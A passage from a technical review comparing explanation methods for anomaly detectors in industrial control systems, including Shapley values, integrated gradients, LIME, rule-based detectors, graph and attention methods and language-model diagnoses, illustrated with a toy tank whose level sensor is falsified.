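| **Average** | **8** | **8** | **0** |

The attacked level sensor now has the same score as the accurate inflow sensor. Before the reaction, the level sensor had the whole score of 4. The arithmetic is correct, since the shares add up to 16, as Shapley values must, and the low inflow contributes as much to the mismatch as the high level. But the calculation doesn't distinguish a false reading from a true reading that changed because of the false one.

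*ASTRO* (2026) presents a Shapley chart for an attack on SWaT in which the targeted level sensors and the flow pumps connected to them rank highest, and treats this as confirmation that the model located the attack. The chart only narrows the search to the right part of the plant, and an operator would still have to find out whether a sensor or a pump was at fault. Koistinen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with attention weights, which showed how a disturbance spread but did not reliably establish the causal chain once controllers had responded.

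Computing Shapley values exactly takes on the order of $2^d$ model evaluations for $d$ inputs, which is too many to compute for 50 sensors over 50 time steps. SHAP, the standard software, uses approximations. Its general-purpose version samples some of the subsets of inputs, so its results can vary from run to run. It also draws replacement values from a set of background recordings, so the choice of recordings affects the results.

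### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score would change if a reading changed slightly. It requires access to the inside of the model, but it is fast. In the form that Fung and colleagues use, a saliency map multiplies each reading by its gradient:

$$g_j = x_j \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}$$

In the tank, this first assigns 8 to the level and 0 to the others, then 16 each to the level and the inflow. The values add up to twice the score, so they are suitable only for ranking. Gradients can also be noisy, because a small change in the input may move it to a steeper or flatter part of the model. The SmoothGrad variant averages the maps for about 50 copies of the input, each with random noise added.

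Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual readings:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The results add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score. For the tank, level, inflow and pump get 4, 0 and 0 before the reaction and 8, 8 and 0 after it, which are exactly the Shapley values. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves that Shapley values match integrated gradients, averaged over the same baselines, up to second-order terms. The tank's score has no higher-order terms, so the two methods agree. A real neural network does have them, so the methods can differ there. But their agreement is weak evidence that either has found the cause.

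### LIME and LEMNA

LIME treats the model as a black box. It generates random points $z_n$ near the actual readings, asks the model for the score at each one, and fits a straight-line approximation:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\ \sum_n \bigl(s(z_n) - \beta_0 - \beta^\top z_n\bigr)^2 + \nu\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

The attributions are the slopes $\beta_j$. The last term is a penalty that pushes small slopes to zero, which keeps the explanation short. When the penalty is light, LIME assigns a slope of 4 to the tank's level and −4 to its inflow, even before the controller reacts. Either lowering the level reading or raising the inflow reading to match it would reduce the score, so LIME doesn't show which reading is false.

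Another problem in a plant is that when several inputs are correlated, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less at random, as *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) points out. The top rank could therefore switch back and forth between two flow meters on the same pipe.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a black-box method for security software and tested it on a malware classifier and on a tool that finds where functions start in program code. LEMNA replaces LIME's single line with a mixture of $K$ linear models, which can follow a curved boundary, and limits how much neighbouring slopes may differ:

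$$y \sim \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(\beta_k^\top z,\ \sigma_k^2\bigr), \qquad \sum_j |\beta_{k,j} - \beta_{k,j-1}| \le C$$

Here $y$ is the model's output, $\pi_k$ is the weight of each linear model, and $C$ sets the limit. According to *Towards interpreting ML-based automated malware detection models* (2021), the limit lets LEMNA treat adjacent features as a group. This suits neighbouring bytes in a program and successive readings of one sensor, but neighbouring columns in a plant's data table may be unrelated. In the tank, a very strict limit would force all three slopes to be equal. Since moving all three readings together leaves the score unchanged, the common slope would be zero and the explanation would assign no importance to any reading.

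The table lists each result as level / inflow / pump. The last column gives the results when the attacker falsifies the inflow.

| Method | False level, before reaction | False level, after reaction | False inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4 / 0 / none | 16 / 0 / none | 4 / 4 / none |
| Subtractive replacement | 4 / 0 / 0 | 12 / 8 / −4 | 0 / 8 / 0 |
| Additive replacement | 4 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 8 / 4 | 0 / 8 / 0 |
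| Shapley values | 4 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 8 / 0 |
| Gradient times reading | 8 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 16 / 0 | 0 / 16 / 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 8 / 0 |
| LIME slopes | 4 / −4 / 0 | 8 / −8 / 0 | −4 / 8 / −4 |

Subtractive replacement is the only method that ranks the false reading first every time. This is partly luck, because it can also fail to do so with a different baseline.

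### Choosing the output to explain

Most attribution software is designed for models with one output, but a plant detector predicts every channel at once, so someone has to choose the number to explain. Fung and colleagues explain the total error when they use saliency maps and integrated gradients. For LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, they follow earlier work by picking the channel with the largest prediction error and treating the detector as a model of that channel alone.

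Idé and colleagues argue that explanations should address why the observed value $y$ differs from the prediction $F(x)$, rather than the prediction itself, because operators want to know the reason for the difference. LIME and Shapley values explain only $F(x)$. Idé and Abe proved that applying attribution methods to $F(x)-y$ instead gives the same attributions. Integrated gradients stay the same because $F(x)-y$ and $F(x)$ have the same gradient with respect to every input. In a Shapley value, $-y$ appears in both terms of each subtraction and cancels. In LIME, the intercept $\beta_0$ absorbs $-y$.

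They illustrated the result with two test points on a wavy surface. Both had the same inputs, but one had an observed value of 1 and the other −1, so the model's errors were in opposite directions. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients gave the two points the same scores.

The proof is correct, and the tank example shows how much it can matter. The detector's prediction of the level is $f$. After the controller reacts, the prediction is −2, and the method attributes all of it to the inflow. The attributions would be the same if the level also read −2 and the plant were healthy. Before the controller reacts, the prediction is 0, which is normal, so every attribution is zero even though an attack is under way. A SHAP chart for the channel with the largest error has the same defect if it explains that channel's predicted value, because the error only determines which channel the chart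 explains and does not enter the attributions.

The argument doesn't apply to the tank's full score, which contains the observed level as an input and squares the errors. If the level reads −2 along with the other two, the score and all the Shapley values fall to 0. Squaring alone helps less than one might expect. For one channel, the gradient of the squared error is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\bigl(F(x)-y\bigr)^2 = 2\,\bigl(F(x)-y\bigr)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

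The deviation now appears, but it multiplies every input's gradient by the same factor. This changes the gradients' size and perhaps their sign, but not their ranking by magnitude. The deviations affect the ranking only when the score sums several channels with different errors, which is a good reason to explain the total score.

The alternative that Idé and colleagues propose, likelihood compensation, looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the inputs that would have made the observed value normal:

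$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{\bigl(y - F(x+\delta)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \nu\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the usual spread of the errors, and the last two terms keep the correction small and confined to a few inputs. The result shows how much an input would have had to change for the observation to look normal. The method doesn't require access to the training data or the model's internals, so customers of closed commercial software can use it. In the case study, such software predicts an office building's electricity use from the weather and the time.

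The meter in that building is presumably accurate, but in the tank the observed value is false. Likelihood compensation can correct only the inputs, so it adds 2 to the inflow reading and flags an accurate sensor. Idé and Abe accept this limit and say that the problem is ill-posed for any method if the observed value is far outside its usual range of error. That seems too pessimistic for a plant with other sensors. One could look for the smallest correction to the whole set of readings that brings the score to zero. After the reaction, that means lowering the level by 4, because the alternative is to raise both the inflow and the pump command by 4. This finds the false reading by a kind of majority vote, so an attacker who falsified two of the three readings would defeat it.

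In practice the theoretical flaw may matter less than the proofs suggest. Idé and Abe took the five worst outliers in each of three public datasets, on house prices and diabetes, and compared the top quarter of inputs under likelihood compensation with the top quarter under other methods. The average overlap was between 80% and 100% for LIME and between 67% and 80% for Shapley values. The signs matched less often, between 48% and 86% of the time. Standard methods thus often picked similar inputs but disagreed about whether a value was too high or too low. But these figures measure agreement with Idé and Abe's own method, and none of the datasets has known causes for the outliers to check the rankings against.

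### Choosing a normal baseline

Several of these methods compare the current state with a normal one, usually the average of the normal data. In a plant with several operating modes, that average may be a state that never occurs.

The choice of baseline can also hide the attacked sensor completely. Suppose the tank has a second normal mode, a low-flow setting in which pump, inflow and level are all at −2. While the plant runs in that mode, an attacker freezes the level reading at 0. The readings are $(-2,-2,0)$ and the score is 4. Against the all-zero baseline, the level reading is unchanged, so its Shapley value is 0 and the untampered inflow sensor is assigned all 4. Against the low-flow baseline, only the level reading differs, so its Shapley value is 4.

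Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, propose a procedure for choosing the baseline:

1. Collect the training observations that the detector scores as almost certainly normal.
2. Cluster them, so that each operating mode forms its own group.
3. Keep a few points at random from each cluster, which stops a common mode from crowding out a rare one.
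4. When an anomaly occurs, choose the kept point nearest to it as the baseline.
5. Compute integrated gradients from that baseline.

The operator can then see the normal state used for comparison, which resembles the expected curve that the power plant operators in the EXPLAIN Project found helpful.

One comparison of integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME used two real faults. The first was a temperature sensor that worked intermittently in an office ventilation unit, with 12 measured quantities. The second was a fuel pump that partly failed on a small aircraft in flight, with 16. Technicians marked the quantities relevant to each fault, and the error was the average gap between these marks and the attributions. On the ventilation unit, the error was 7.5% for integrated gradients, 13.1% for SHAP and 13.8% for LIME. On the aircraft, it was 6.0% for integrated gradients, 7.4% for SHAP and 12.8%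 for LIME. These percentages look small partly because the error is averaged over every quantity, including the irrelevant ones.

The ventilation result is a large improvement, but it comes from one fault. Only one of the three methods compared used the carefully chosen baseline, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from that baseline. An artificial test by Fung and colleagues suggests that the baseline matters. They altered a single input to plant detectors so that it was the only source of error, and integrated gradients with an average baseline did worse than the plain saliency map. They suggest that no single reference state represents normal operation well. Using a sample of reference states instead can make the attributions unstable. When Idé and Abe redrew a background sample of 100 rows ten times, the Shapley value of one input varied by more than its own size.

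The ranking can also depend on how "nearest" is defined. Sipple and Youssef consider two distances equally suitable: straight-line distance and city-block distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. In the earlier false-level example, the state after the controller's reaction is $(-2,-2,2)$. If the baseline can be either the all-zero state or the low-flow mode, the straight-line distances are about 3.5 and 4, so the all-zero state is nearer and the level ties with the inflow. The city-block distances are 6 and 4, so the low-flow mode is nearer and the level gets the whole score of 16.

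### Grouping time steps by sensor

A detector with a 10-second window and 69 inputs has 690 values to explain. An operator can't inspect a single past reading, such as a level sensor's value seven seconds ago, so the usual solution is to compute an attribution for each value and add up those from the same sensor. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups the values before computing attributions. It treats all of a device's readings in the window as a single player in the Shapley formula and replaces them together or not at all.

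Grouping readings by device reduces the 690 players to 44 on SWaT, one for each device that was active in the data. Computing time stays nearly constant as the window grows, because a longer window adds readings to each group without adding groups. The method can instead group readings by time step, to show when an attack began or ended, or by stage of the plant.

The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For those 21, ShaTS ranked an attacked device first 14 times, compared with 6 for ordinary SHAP with the values added up afterwards. It ranked the right stage first 19 times, compared with 8 for SHAP. In one attack on a chemical sensor, AIT504, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total attribution, while SHAP gave it 17.8% and spread the rest widely. When both methods missed the valve MV303, ShaTS pointed to another valve in the same stage, which would still direct someone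 to the right part of the plant.

Grouping may not account for all of this large gap. ShaTS sampled 880 subsets for each of the 44 devices. SHAP, on its automatic setting, sampled 3,428 subsets in total to estimate 690 values, so some of the scatter in its results may be sampling noise. The detector was also unusual. It learned from labelled attacks, and because the data were split in short alternating stretches, parts of the same attack could fall into both the training and the test data. A plant that trains its detector only on normal operation would not have these advantages. Finally, 12.1% of the background recordings came from attacks, so the replacement values were not always normal.

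Other groups have adapted Shapley values to time series. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) does so for nuclear reactor signals, to judge whether an anomaly comes from falsified data or another cause, such as a faulty sensor. The tank example is a reason for caution, because Shapley values alone don't distinguish a false reading from a genuine reaction.

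### Valves that are open or closed

Of the 44 active devices in SWaT, 19 are valves, pumps and similar equipment with a few distinct states. Most attribution methods treat these states as ordinary numbers. If a valve is open 70% of the time, its average is 0.7, a position it never takes. Integrated gradients use half-open positions between the baseline and the actual input, and a saliency map measures the effect of opening the valve very slightly. The detector never saw such inputs in training, so its response to them has little meaning. Fung and colleagues suspect this is why attribution methods did worst on these actuators.

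They recommend modelling such variables as states. A common way is to give each state its own column, with a 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. But a method that replaces columns separately can then produce a valve that is both open and closed, or neither. ShaTS avoids this by grouping all the columns of a device. It then makes sense to ask what the score would be if this valve had been in its other state.

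### Replacing sensors that move together

The same difficulty arises between devices. To compute the tank's Shapley values, the method had to score states such as a low inflow with a normal pump command, which the plant would rarely or never produce. Shapley values of this type are interventional: they replace the missing readings without regard to the ones that remain. Conditional Shapley values fill in what the missing readings would normally be, given the ones that remain. If $X$ is a random normal state and $\bar{S}$ stands for the readings outside $S$, the two definitions are

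$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

ShaTS is also interventional. It takes the values for all the missing devices from the same recorded moment, so these values are consistent with each other but may not be consistent with those of the remaining devices.

For the tank, suppose the three readings normally rise and fall together over a wide range, with small errors of equal size between pump and inflow and between inflow and level. If only the level is known to be 2, the conditional method fills in an inflow and a pump command of about 2, and the score is near zero. A high level alone therefore adds almost nothing to the score, which now depends on disagreement between the readings. After the controller reacts, the conditional Shapley values are 9.3 for the level, 5.3 for the inflow and 1.3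 for the pump command, so the tie disappears and the attacked sensor ranks first.

Before the controller reacts, the conditional values are 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3, whereas the interventional method correctly assigns all the blame to the level reading. The conditional shares are 58%, 33% and 8% both before and after the reaction, because the reaction changes the size of the disagreement but not its pattern. Conditional values are steadier, but they always assign some blame to neighbouring readings that are correct.

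Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, apply the conditional idea to one sensor at a time. To judge a sensor, their method searches the normal recordings for windows in which the other sensors behaved most like they do now, copies the sensor's readings from those windows, and measures how far the score falls. They also prove a limit on how much this can differ from drawing the sensor's readings from all normal data:

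$$\bigl|\phi_j^{\text{cond}} - \phi_j^{\text{marg}}\bigr| \le L \cdot W_1\bigl(p(W_j \mid W_{-j}),\ p(W_j)\bigr)$$

Here $W_j$ is the sensor's readings over the window, $W_{-j}$ is the readings of all the other sensors, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score changes with that sensor's readings. $W_1$ measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. If a sensor is unrelated to the rest, the two distributions are the same and the choice of method makes no difference. In a tightly coupled plant, the distributions are far apart, so the two methods can produce very different results.

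For the tank after the reaction, their procedure would ideally give 16 to the level, 8 to the inflow and 0 to the pump. But to judge the inflow, it has to find normal moments with a high level and a low pump command, and there are none. The nearest match will resemble either the high level or the low pump command, and the inflow's score depends on which. More severe attacks have fewer comparable normal moments.

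Mishra and colleagues call the gap between the two methods a bias in the ordinary one. This assumes that the conditional answer is correct, and for an operator looking for the broken component, it often is the better answer. A developer who wants to know what the detector computes has reason to prefer the interventional answer, since it shows how the model responds to its inputs, however unlikely they are. Neither method includes the fact needed to resolve the tank example, which is that the controller acts on the level reading and the pump follows. Correlations can't establish that direction, so methods such as *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) add the plant's dependencies to the attribution.

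## Explanations built from rules, plant structure and language models

Engineers know which pump in a plant fills which tank, and that a controller stops the pump when the tank is full. No attribution method can extract this knowledge from a table of readings. An explanation can use it if someone writes it down as rules, builds it into a graph of the plant, or gives it to a language model as text.

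### Rules that a healthy plant obeys

*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) defines an invariant as a physical or logical condition that every state of the system must satisfy. For example, if the pump is on, the flow must be above zero. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, gives the example of a tank whose inlet valve may be open only when the water level is below the maximum. If that rule is broken, water is running into a full tank, and the operator knows roughly what to do. The broken rule is also a faithful explanation by construction, because breaking it is what triggered the alarm.

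Engineers can write such rules by hand. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes an event in which people attacked a water treatment testbed. The testbed's defenders had derived rules from the plant's design and coded them into each controller, which checked them in every control cycle. Some rules always applied, while others applied only when the plant was in a particular state.

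Rules can also locate a fault. In the three-reading tank from the previous section, one rule is that the level follows the inflow, and the other is that the inflow follows the pump command. If an attacker falsifies the level, only the first rule breaks, both before and after the controller reacts. The inflow and the pump command still agree, which points to the level as the false reading. If the attacker falsifies the inflow, both rules break, and the inflow is the only reading they share. Checking which rules break therefore identifies the false reading even where Shapley values tied. This works only if a single reading is false and the equipment is sound. A leak, for example, would break the first rule even if every sensor were correct.

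Real readings are noisy, so a rule needs a tolerance. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes software that extracts rules from a recording of normal operation. To find a tank's water balance, it fits changes in the level to all the measured flows and keeps equations that explain at least 60% of the variation. It then sets the tolerance of each rule $j$ on separate clean data:

$$\varepsilon_j = 1.5 \times Q_{0.999}\bigl(|r_j|\bigr)$$

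Here $r_j$ is how far the readings deviate from the rule, and $Q_{0.999}$ is the 99.9th percentile. The margin keeps turbulence and sensor noise from raising alarms, but a falsified reading that stays within the tolerance breaks no rule.

Some proposed rules are wrong. *INVARLLM* (2024) has a language model propose rules and then tests them statistically on plant data. For SWaT, a rule had to score at least 0.386 to pass. One flow rule scored 0.348 until the researchers added the flows from other connected pipes, which raised it to 0.712. An alarm from the original rule would have given an operator a clear explanation that left out those pipes.

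Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, build a whole detector from rules about flows, levels, valves and sensor ranges. Each rule $i$ produces a violation score $s_i(t)$, and the detector uses the largest:

$$S(t) = \max_i s_i(t)$$

The score is a maximum, not an average, so a single rule accounts for all of it at any moment. A brief violation is often noise, so the software also tracks which rules stay broken and for how long. The detector failed completely without this tracking. When tracking was included, it gave 4 false alarms on HAI, an industrial control dataset, and 21 on BATADAL, a water network dataset. Isolation Forest, a general-purpose outlier detector, gave 328 and 127.

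A rule may also hold only in some operating modes. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that learns separate rules for each combination of valve and pump states. For every sensor, it records the normal range of 13 features, such as average level, trend and variability. The explanation can then be that the level should be rising with this valve open, but it is flat. If the current state doesn't reliably match any learned context, the software marks the case as ambiguous, which reflects the uncertainty better than a forced verdict would.

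### Recovering a controller's logic from data

Many of the rules engineers would want already exist in the controllers' programs. However, *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) reports that several state-owned operators classify this code as confidential, and that some vendors withhold it even from the operators. *SRLR* therefore recovers the logic from a controller's inputs and outputs by symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data.

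A neural network proposes formulas one symbol at a time. The software scores each formula by how well it predicts the controller's output and uses the scores to train the network to propose better ones. Zhou and colleagues adapt the search to industrial controllers by penalizing complicated formulas, discarding the worst-fitting data points as probable outliers, and fitting a separate formula to each operating mode. For controllers that use integrals and derivatives, they also search in the frequency domain, where these operations become simple fractions.

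The penalty matters more for the explanation than for the accuracy. In one test, the true formula was a weighted sum of a sensor's last three readings:

$$y(t) = 0.8\,x(t) + 0.16\,x(t-1) + 0.032\,x(t-2)$$

Without the penalty or the outlier step, the search returned

$$y(t) = 0.2307\,x(t-1) + \frac{x(t)}{\dfrac{0.2585\,x(t-1)}{x(t-1)+x(t-2)} + 1.1842}$$

With the penalty, it returned coefficients of 0.7958, 0.1653 and 0.0308, close to the true values. The wrong formula still scored slightly higher than the nearly correct one, 0.9966 against 0.9959 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, so a formula can predict a controller's behavior almost perfectly and still misdescribe its logic.

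On SWaT the method produced 15 rules that held throughout the training data. One of them predicts when pump P205, in the chemical dosing stage, should run:

$$a^3 f - b f' + b - 2b' \ge 0$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are readings from two chemical analysers, $f$ is a flow, and a prime marks a delayed reading. When attackers switched the pump off, the rule still predicted "on", and the mismatch raised an alarm that identified the right pump. Anyone can compute this rule, but it gives no physical reason why the cube of a chemical reading should control the pump, and a process engineer would struggle to supply one.

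Zhou and colleagues designed the method for attacks on controllers and assume that sensor readings haven't been falsified. By their count, 11 of SWaT's 36 attacks falsify sensors that have no consistent relationship with an actuator, so the recovered logic can't be used to detect them. For these attacks they add simple limits, such as a tank level between 780 and 1,020 mm, but an attacker who freezes the reading at 900 mm stays within that range.

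### Spreading responsibility over a graph

*From Graphs to Gradients* represents the plant as a graph. Its nodes are sensors and actuators, and its edges join components that depend on each other according to the process layout and control logic. Each state of the plant has an "energy", which is low for normal combinations of readings and high for contradictory ones:

$$E(x) = \sum_{(i,j)} \phi_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \sum_i \phi_i(x_i)$$

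The term $\phi_{ij}$ measures how badly two connected readings fit together, and $\phi_i$ how unusual a reading is by itself. The method then calculates several scores for each component:

- Local sensitivity is the size of the gradient $|\partial E/\partial x_i|$. For a valve, it is the difference in energy between open and closed, which avoids half-open positions.
- Free energy combines the average energy and the remaining uncertainty of the rest of the plant when the component has a given value. The software estimates it by sampling many states.
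- Curvature shows how quickly the sensitivity itself changes, and how far it depends on a neighbour. The software computes it only for the top-ranked components.

The anomaly score of the three-reading tank already has this form, with its two squared errors as the pairwise terms. When the level reading is false, the local sensitivities for level, inflow and pump are 4, 4 and 0 before the controller reacts, and 8, 8 and 0 afterwards. As with LIME, level and inflow tie because changing either reading would reduce the mismatch. Adding identical terms $\phi_i$ for all three readings would break the tie before the reaction, when only the level is unusual. The tie would return after the reaction, because the level is then as far above normal as the inflow is below it.

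The paper's example is an overflow of SWaT's first tank. An attacker freezes the level reading at a low value, so the controller leaves the inflow pump on and the outlet valve closed until the tank overflows. The paper reports that its explanation matches this sequence, but it gives no scores for the case.

This case is harder than it looks because the controller should produce the same combination of a low level, a running pump and a closed outlet valve whenever a tank needs filling. The edges between these three components should therefore have low energy. The contradiction appears only over time, as water keeps entering and the reading doesn't rise, but the energy function describes a single moment. The paper leaves changes over time to future work. Components downstream may register the overflow, but they would show its effects rather than its cause.

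On SWaT's logged attacks, the top-ranked component was always a correct one in the largest graphs, while the score for GNNExplainer, a method that explains the predictions of graph neural networks, stayed close to zero. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The first-place score was low in graphs with few variables, where the task should be easier, and a broader measure of the whole ranking fell as the graph grew. GNNExplainer is also the only baseline, and a simple ranking by prediction error would have been more informative.

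The edges have no direction, so the method can't distinguish cause from effect. The paper acknowledges this and relies on an engineer to supply the direction from knowledge of the control logic and the order of events.

### Attention weights read as causes

The graph network that Koistinen and colleagues trained learns its own edges. It summarizes the last minute of each component's readings as a list of numbers $h_i$, and then mixes in information from other components:

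$$h_i' = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j + \beta h_i$$

$v_j$ is the information from component $j$, and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ determines how much of it component $i$ receives. The network keeps the six largest weights for each component and predicts that component's reading from $h_i'$. When an alarm sounds, the software shows the three components with the largest prediction errors and draws the edges with the largest weights to and from them. An operator can read these edges as paths along which the disturbance spread.

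Sometimes this works well. When attackers falsified DPIT301, a pressure sensor in the backwash system, the alarm came about 14 minutes later and listed that sensor, a flow meter and a pump from another stage. The heavy edges between these distant stages match a documented effect of the attack. In an attack on pump P102, the alarm listed a flow meter and two valves but not the pump. Koistinen and colleagues still counted the causes as correctly identified because an edge led from the flow meter to P102. But edges also led from that meter to several other components, so an operator would have had little reason to pick P102.

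Of 20 alarms on the physical data, 15 named an attacked or directly affected component, and 12 came with causes that the researchers judged right or partly right. "Partly right" includes links between the correct two components with the direction reversed, which would lead an operator to mistake the effect for the cause. The researchers did the grading themselves and say that they are not experts on the plant.

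Even within the model, an edge with a large attention weight may not show what drove the output. A large weight on a small $v_j$ contributes little, the term $\beta h_i$ in the formula bypasses attention, and the final prediction step may make little use of the information the edge carries. Language model researchers debated this in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could often substitute very different weights without changing a model's prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of other possible weights doesn't make the learned ones meaningless, and they proposed tests to decide when the learned weights are informative.

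An experiment can show whether an explanation is faithful to a particular model. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) weakens the attention on one edge of a graph network at a time and compares the change in output with the explanation's score for that edge. Koistinen and colleagues instead compared their edges with plant documents, which tests whether the edges are right about the plant but not whether they are faithful to the model.

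They respond to critics of attention by giving the network a rough diagram of the plant in advance. Without the diagram, the network drew edges between pumps and valves only because they behaved alike, even when they were far apart. With it, these edges disappeared from the explanation of an attack on the chemical sensor AIT504. They concede that a diagram may also suppress real long-distance effects. The diagram also weakens the evidence, because edges can be expected to agree with a diagram that the researchers gave the model.

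KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* goes further by letting the network learn only along existing physical connections. It reports detection comparable to the best existing methods, with fewer parameters. Every edge in its explanations corresponds to a physical connection in the plant, which rules out the most absurd explanations, but an edge may still be unrelated to the alarm.

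Using attention to check a network's detections is more modest and seems easier to defend. A version of the network trained on traffic records without message contents detected nine attacks, but the alarms pointed to the wrong controllers and the edges made no sense. Koistinen and colleagues concluded that the detections were luck, which the number of detections alone would not have shown.

### Written diagnoses by language models

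A ranking or a graph leaves the operator to work out what the fault means. Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, a master's dissertation, hands that job to a language model in five steps:

1. A detector raises an alarm, and a combination of three attribution methods ranks the components.
2. The software calculates how the top component's readings departed from normal.
3. It retrieves passages about that component from a store of 230 documents. These describe SWaT's parts, connections and stages, along with the 83 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
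4. A language model infers what an attacker might be trying to achieve, and the software retrieves the matching techniques.
5. The language model writes a summary, possible causes, likely consequences and recommended countermeasures.

An error at any step can carry through to a fluent explanation. In one attack on two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502, the attribution wrongly gave the top rank to AIT201, the drifting conductivity sensor described earlier. The language model then wrote a confident account of a minor conductivity disturbance and missed the attack. When Dutta supplied the top three components instead of only the first, the model identified the two attacked sensors and gave less weight to the third. This is only one case, but passing on several candidates takes little effort and seems sensible.

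Retrieval is another weak point. Dutta compared the full system with a simpler one on eight attacks for which the attribution was correct. The simpler system retrieved documents without filtering them by component or by the attacker's aim. The full system scored 1.875 out of 2 for naming relevant attack techniques, and the simpler one scored 0.75. In one explanation, the simpler system made up a catalogue number for a technique, an error most readers would not check for. The full system scored only 1.25 for describing the physical consequences, even though it had the right component.

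The design is also biased toward explanations that involve an attacker. The system looks up attack techniques for every anomaly, so it may well explain a worn valve as sabotage.

Six people with little or no experience of industrial control rated the full system's explanations 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness, but they saw only cases with a correct attribution. The false account of the conductivity disturbance was worded just as confidently, so there is no reason to think they would have trusted it less. The explanations were also slow, taking 16 seconds on average, which is nearly all the time an operator at Northumbrian Water has for an alarm at peak times.

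Kampourakis and colleagues restrict the language model much more tightly. It receives only the detector's record of broken rules, must cite the number of each rule it relies on, and can't change the alarm. An operator can check that a cited rule was broken, but not that the suggested cause follows from it. Woo and colleagues also give their language model structured evidence and ask it for hypotheses and checks to carry out. But they let it decide ambiguous cases, where an invented detail could change the verdict as well as the wording of the explanation.

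In all three systems, the language model usually explains a decision made by another program, so its explanation can be no more faithful than the evidence it receives. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses the language model itself as the detector. The model classifies messages on a control network as normal or critical and cites the parts of the message behind each decision. The researchers could therefore test the citations by altering the cited parts, and they found that these parts often affected the decision. On two public datasets, the model detected critical messages about as well as strong conventional classifiers.

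### Should the detector itself be readable?

In a 2019 essay, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explaining black box models after the fact is a mistake. A post hoc explanation can't always agree with the model, because then people could use the explanation instead. It must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and a reader can't tell which. Rudin also disputed that readable models are less accurate, arguing that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful. She proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well.

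Plant data suit this argument because each column is a named sensor or valve with a physical meaning. The main difficulty is that rules are not always readable. Zachary Lipton had already pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The rule for P205, for example, is hard to read because it includes a cubed chemical reading. The security practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues also had trouble with other people's rules.

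Readable models also can't represent every controller. Zhou and colleagues exclude controllers that solve an optimization problem at every step, because no short formula describes them. Kampourakis and colleagues accept that rules take work to write, but argue that the effort grows with the number of different kinds of process, not the number of sensors, since engineers can reuse a rule written for one valve and tank on the next pair.

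The accuracy results on plant data mostly support Rudin. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged moments that are real attacks with the share of attack moments that the detector flags. On SWaT, the rules of Zhou and colleagues scored 0.83, against 0.76 for the best of nine neural detectors. On a simulated power grid controller, the rules scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on three kinds of attack, and the best neural detector between 0.97 and 0.99. All these scores are inflated, because the researchers used the test labels to choose each alarm threshold. Even so, they show no sign that readability reduces accuracy. The comparison by Shi and colleagues shows no sign of this either, since the detector with explicit process models gave far fewer false alarms than the other four.

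A simple detector is not necessarily accurate or self-explanatory. Koistinen and colleagues tried two classical methods, K-means and a support vector machine, which wrongly flagged more than 80% of normal moments. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes how a University of Bristol team compared a statistical detector with a neural one on SWaT. The statistical detector found more attacks but gave more false alarms, and together the two caught all but one of 41 attacks. The team still added SHAP and LIME to both, so it did not treat even the simpler detector as its own explanation.

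The successful readable detectors are all built on knowledge of how the plant works. This suggests checking rules first and using a neural network for the anomalies that the rules miss. The screen should then show which of the two raised the alarm, because a broken rule is a reason to act, whereas an attribution only suggests where to look.

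## Explaining recommended actions in power grids and air traffic control

When an AI raises an alarm, the operator wants to know what went wrong, but when it recommends an action, the operator has to decide whether to carry it out. To decide, the operator asks why the AI recommended this action, why it didn't recommend another, and what will happen if the action is carried out. An attribution can help answer only the first question. Answering the second requires a comparison with alternative actions, and answering the third requires a prediction.

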